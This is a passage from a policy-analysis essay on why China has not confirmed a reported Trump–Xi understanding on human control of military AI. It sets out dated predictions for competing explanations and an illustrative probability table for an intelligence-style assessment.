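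However, Rosato argues only that states cannot be confident about each other's intentions, and most decisions require much less than confidence. An official can reasonably send Beijing a private request without knowing that China means well, as long as a useful answer is likely enough to justify the small effort. Critics including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd disputed Rosato's argument in the same journal. His argument also counts against the suspicious reading, because if outsiders cannot know Chinese intentions, they cannot learn from a silence that those intentions are bad. Rosato would answer that a government should then prepare for the worst. That is reasonable when the possible loss is enormous, but much less so for an incident hotline.

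Some of the explanations concern not deep intentions but ordinary facts, such as whether a ministry had instructions or which paragraph it disliked. Diplomats can sometimes learn these facts by asking.

A second objection is that the charitable explanations can excuse anything. When China says nothing it is slow, when it refuses it is protecting its face, and when it attacks the proposal it is afraid of containment. This is a fair complaint, and the remedy is for anyone who favours an explanation to make a prediction with a date that could turn out wrong. For instance:

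- Slow decisions: by 30 June 2027 China will name the officials who staff its end of the AI incident channel, without a new American concession on chips.
- Face: within three months of a private request, China will accept a clause that it declined in public.
- Doubt about motives: within six months of an American offer that omits the clause China objected to, Chinese officials will send questions or a redraft.
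- Different reading of the risk: by the middle of 2028 a Chinese national standard will tell developers to test for self-improvement and escape.
- Bad faith: if China joins a vague pledge on AI in 2027, it will reject every proposed way of checking compliance during the following year.

A failed prediction would not refute an explanation, but its supporters should become less confident in it instead of finding a new reason for the delay. The predictions about face and motives will remain untested if Washington never makes the offers they depend on. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues for bringing forecasting closer to structured techniques such as Heuer's. Dated predictions are an easy place to start because an office can score them and learn whose readings of China prove accurate.

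The third objection is that the motive hardly matters, because Washington would need to verify any serious limit anyway. This is largely right for a limit on the most capable systems. A sincere government may have an insincere successor, and American companies would not slow down just because an analyst was 70% confident of China's sincerity.

The motive still affects how to negotiate verification. In 1963 the Soviet Union called inspections a cover for spying, while Americans suspected it of wanting to cheat. The negotiators avoided the dispute by choosing a limit that each side could check from outside the other's territory. A similar redesign might work if Beijing resists inspectors because it fears espionage, but if it plans to cheat, it would probably resist the redesigned checks too. The motive also matters for small steps that need no verification, such as a warning about an escaped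 AI agent, because the only question is whether the offer is worth making.

### A model assessment

China's lack of confirmation of the military AI understanding is a suitable example because an American official said the two presidents had agreed to it. Below is how an assessment written in early December 2026 might read. Its percentages are judgments, included to illustrate the format.

Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Why has China not confirmed this?

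The Chinese summary is the most authoritative source because it reports Xi's own words, but it mentions only human control of AI in general. Xi had used nearly the same words in September. The American claim rests on remarks to reporters, in which Bessent described the understanding in two different ways. No joint text has appeared. The Lima sentence of 2024 shows that the two governments can publish matching words when officials have negotiated them.

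Xi most likely agreed to nothing so specific, in which case China would have nothing to confirm. The next most likely explanation is that he agreed in conversation but the armed forces have not yet approved a text. The second column of figures below shows the chance, under each explanation, that by 30 June 2027 China will publish wording that specifically requires human involvement in military decisions made with AI.

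| Explanation | Probability now | Chance of confirmation | Probability if China confirms | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi agreed to nothing specific | 50% | 10% | 27% | 55% |
| Slow decisions | 20% | 50% | 53% | 12% |
| Different reading of the risk | 12% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| Bad faith | 8% | 20% | 9% | 8% |
| Face or protest | 5% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Doubt about motives | 5% | 10% | 3% | 6% |

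The weakest point is that the first row depends on the Chinese summary being reasonably complete. If an American transcript showed Xi accepting Bessent's wording, that explanation would no longer hold, and slow decisions and bad faith would both become more likely explanations.

American officials should next privately send China one sentence on military AI, as short as the Lima sentence, and agree on a date for a reply. The probability of bad faith stays at 8 or 9% whether or not China confirms the sentence, so nobody should cite the outcome as proof that Beijing was honest or dishonest. This assessment is due for review on 1 July 2027, or sooner if either government publishes a text.
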